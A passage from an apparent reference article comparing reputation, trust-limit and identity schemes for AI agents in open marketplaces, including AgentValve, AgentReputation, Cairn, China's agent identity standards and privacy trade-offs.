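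Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 100 sample payments on a network of 1,055 members, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. For 44 of the payments, the network didn't contain enough trust by any route. Half of the payments went through under the loosest rules tested, and nearly all did in larger and denser simulated networks. The system is therefore most likely to refuse honest business when a market is new. A common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents in transaction fees.

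AgentValve limits how much money is at risk at one moment, but an operator can still build up trust honestly and then steal, because each satisfied client raises Tally's limit. AgentValve is also weak when clients are slow to detect theft, because it counts a payment as neutral and releases the trust if the client hasn't reported by a deadline. The florist took weeks to learn of its loss, so with a one-week deadline, Tally's operator could steal up to the limit several times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that longer deadlines would tie up honest agents' trust.

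### Ratings that require a purchase

Reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries rarely show that they have paid the agent they rate. AgentValve accepts reports only about payments it has processed, and only from the two parties to each payment, so a stranger can't post a false complaint for a fraction of a cent.

A rival can still make purchases and then complain falsely, which destroys trust between the honest agents along the route. To do this, it must first pay honest agents and rate them well. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes have at most ten links, each dollar a rival has paid to honest agents lets it destroy at most $9 of trust. Attacks reached this limit in a worst-case network they built. In the network based on Ethereum, the damage averaged at most $3.60 per dollar. But a rival gets something for its money and may get a refund, so its real cost could be much lower.

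An operator's copies can hire each other, so a receipt doesn't prove that the buyer and seller are independent. Such purchases would raise Tally's score in a marketplace that averages ratings, but in AgentValve they create trust only among the operator's own accounts, so the operator gains nothing.

### Two designs for the record itself

Two proposals differ on what a record should hold. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each type of work, with ratings counting for more when stricter checks support them. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a running service where agents pool their experience of tools, data sources and other agents.

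| | AgentReputation | Cairn |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One for each type of work | An overall score, with reviewers' reasons and separate scores for qualities such as speed and safety |
| Which ratings count most | Recent ones with strict checks behind them | Recent ones to which the reviewer gave a high weight |
| A new agent | May have to post a larger deposit or start with low-risk jobs | Gets a middling score marked as having no evidence |
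| Tests | None | Simulations and use of the live service |

Chishti and colleagues illustrate their idea with a security check of software that controls $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, along with ten security jobs that only automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security jobs, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the security jobs successful. A single overall score would probably favour the first candidate, but AgentReputation would favour the second, because only the security jobs count and experts checked its work. Similarly, Tally's good record for matching invoices would not qualify it to manage investments.

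The difficulty is measuring how strict a check is, which the paper leaves open, along with how to stop agents and checkers from colluding. Strict checks also cost money, so cheap jobs might never produce much evidence.

Cairn makes rating cheap. After an agent uses a tool, a small language model reads part of the result and submits a score between 0 and 1. Cairn keeps two totals for everything it rates, one for good evidence and one for bad, and both start at 1. A score of s adds s to the good total and 1 − s to the bad one, multiplied by a weight that the reviewer chooses. Anything above the starting value halves every three days. If n is the evidence that remains, the overall score is

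n/(n + 3) × good/(good + bad) + 3/(n + 3) × 0.5.

One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.50 to 0.46, which protects it from a single liar. If 20 clients gave Tally a 0 on the same day, its score would fall to about 0.10. But after 30 days without ratings it would be back at 0.50, the same as an agent that nobody had rated. A thief could therefore clear its score by waiting a month, without taking a new name. Good ratings fade too, and even 400 perfect ratings on one day would leave a score of only 0.51 a month later. Fading this fast makes sense for ratings of a website that breaks and gets repaired, but a record of theft should last much longer.

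In simulations, Cairn's scores for unreliable agents were on average within 0.02 of their true success rates. When agents that had worked well began to fail, it detected 95% of them before the simulation ended. However, its scores became unreliable once nearly half the reviewers were dishonest. Anyone who can create thousands of accounts can reach that share, so Cairn needs some way to tell reviewers apart. It requires a key to post ratings, but the key doesn't show who controls it.

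In the simulations, Cairn identified liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random. Detection nearly failed when agents refused to deal with anyone who had a low score, because new evidence about the liars stopped arriving. A marketplace may therefore need to pay for occasional test jobs with agents that clients avoid.

Chard and colleagues also tested the live service's search, which finds tools suited to a task. It listed the right tool among its top five results 65% of the time overall but only 34% for tools with mostly bad ratings. A tool may therefore be unsafe even if a client searches Cairn and finds no warning.

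### Official schemes

China has gone furthest towards a national scheme. In June 2026 its market regulator released standards for connecting AI agents. They are meant to establish a unified identity system for all agents, according to *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (News, 2026). Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that the topics of the seven standards include identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, and tool use. At a conference in July, officials issued more than 2,000 codes to agents that serve key industries.

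China's interconnection standards for AI agents are guidance, so they don't compel anyone to register. AFPBB News' *「AI」にID 中国初のインテリジェントエージェント相互接続標準体系が発表* describes them as a response to agents from different makers that couldn't work together and whose identities were hard to trace. A unique code for each agent would help with tracing, but by itself it doesn't show whether the agent's model has changed or how many other codes its operator holds. Estonia also plans to give AI agents digital identities, according to Biometric Update.

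Registration of agent identities is still small in scale. Zhang and colleagues report that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain markets by October 2026, about three times the number in the May data from the previous section.

Engineers who design the internet's shared protocols discussed the problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session on OAuth and on identities for running software. One topic was that engineers have not always clearly distinguished a program's identity from that of one running copy. Another session, called AUDIT, was an exploratory discussion about tracing what agents do on other people's authority. Such discussions can lead to a working group.

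Better protocols won't be enough in open markets unless somebody issues identities that others trust. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares this to secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to almost any site. The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no such issuer exists. Cancelling a stolen or outdated credential is also hard when nobody keeps a list of everyone who might check it. Moltbook shows how much the link to a person matters. When the platform had more than 1.5 million agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them.

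### Privacy, power and newcomers

Records that let the florist trace Tally can also let others trace the florist. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to book a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airlines might see only that someone looked at flights, but a full record of the agent's instructions would reveal the condition, the budget and the job search. If several services could recognise the same agent, they could combine their records.

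As agents take over more of people's activities, logs of what the agents do reveal more about their users' lives. In 2024 Chan and colleagues warned that governments or hosting companies could use such logs for unjustified surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through a few companies. The logs would also attract criminals. A thief who knew which agents moved large sums and which websites they visited would know where to plant a forged invoice.

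Some of this harm is avoidable. An intermediary could verify Tally's operator and reveal the name only in a dispute, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. A bank can often check that an agent has authority to pay without learning who granted that authority. Investigators could get access to particular log entries instead of the whole log. The once-only pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed would let a marketplace limit each operator to one name without knowing who the operator is.

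Privacy still conflicts with accountability, because an operator who uses a different pseudonym in each marketplace can escape a bad record by moving to another. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for more identification as the stakes rise. An agent that compares prices could stay anonymous, while one that moves $9,000 of other people's money would need a verified operator whose proven thefts every marketplace could see.

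Whoever issues identities gains power over who can trade. A government could revoke the identity of an agent that serves its critics, and a large technology company could make its own agents easier to verify than a rival's. Several issuers would reduce this danger, but an operator could then get an identity from each. AgentValve has no central operator, but it relies on a set of trusted agents chosen at the start, and newcomers depend on them.

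Newcomers also bear much of the burden of this protection. AgentValve lets a new provider buy its initial trust with a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust. An honest agent that wants clients to be able to pay it $200 must first give up $200. This makes it pointless to open an account just to steal that $200, but like any entry fee, it is hardest on small operators. Agents with good records also attract more jobs, which earn them more ratings. Low-risk trial jobs would let newcomers prove themselves at less expense, provided an operator can't repeat the trials under new names.

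### How the measures compare

The table gives this reference's judgement of how far each measure would help if it worked as its designers intend. Most measures leave at least one way to escape, so a marketplace would need several. For Tally, the most useful combination would probably be a verified operator, notice of every build change, and a limit on how much the operator's agents can handle in total before clients have had time to complain.

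| Measure | Copying | Replacement | Mobility | False witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs linked to a verified operator | Yes, links all the operator's copies | No, the ID can stay the same | Yes, where markets share IDs | Partly, exposes reviewers with the same operator |
| Real-time monitoring | Partly, can spot copies acting together | Partly, can spot unusual acts | No | No |
| Signed logs | Partly, if each copy has its own ID | Partly, if entries name the build | Partly, if other markets can see them | Partly, others can check conflicting accounts |
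| Authenticated delegation | Partly, limits what each copy may do | No | No | No |
| Fingerprints of builds | Partly, one small edit hides the link | Yes, if they cover the model | Partly, if markets share them | No |
| Succession rules | Partly, if the copies cooperate | No, they allow a new model | Partly, keep an honest agent's history together | No |
| AgentValve | Yes, fake accounts share one limit | No | Partly, newcomers start with little trust | Partly, false complaints cost money |
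| Ratings that require a purchase | No, copies can buy from each other | No | No | Partly, each false rating costs more |
| AgentReputation | No | Partly, recent work counts for more | No | Partly, strict checks count for more |
| Cairn | No | Partly, old ratings fade quickly | Partly, any market can look up a known name | Partly, while most reviewers are honest |
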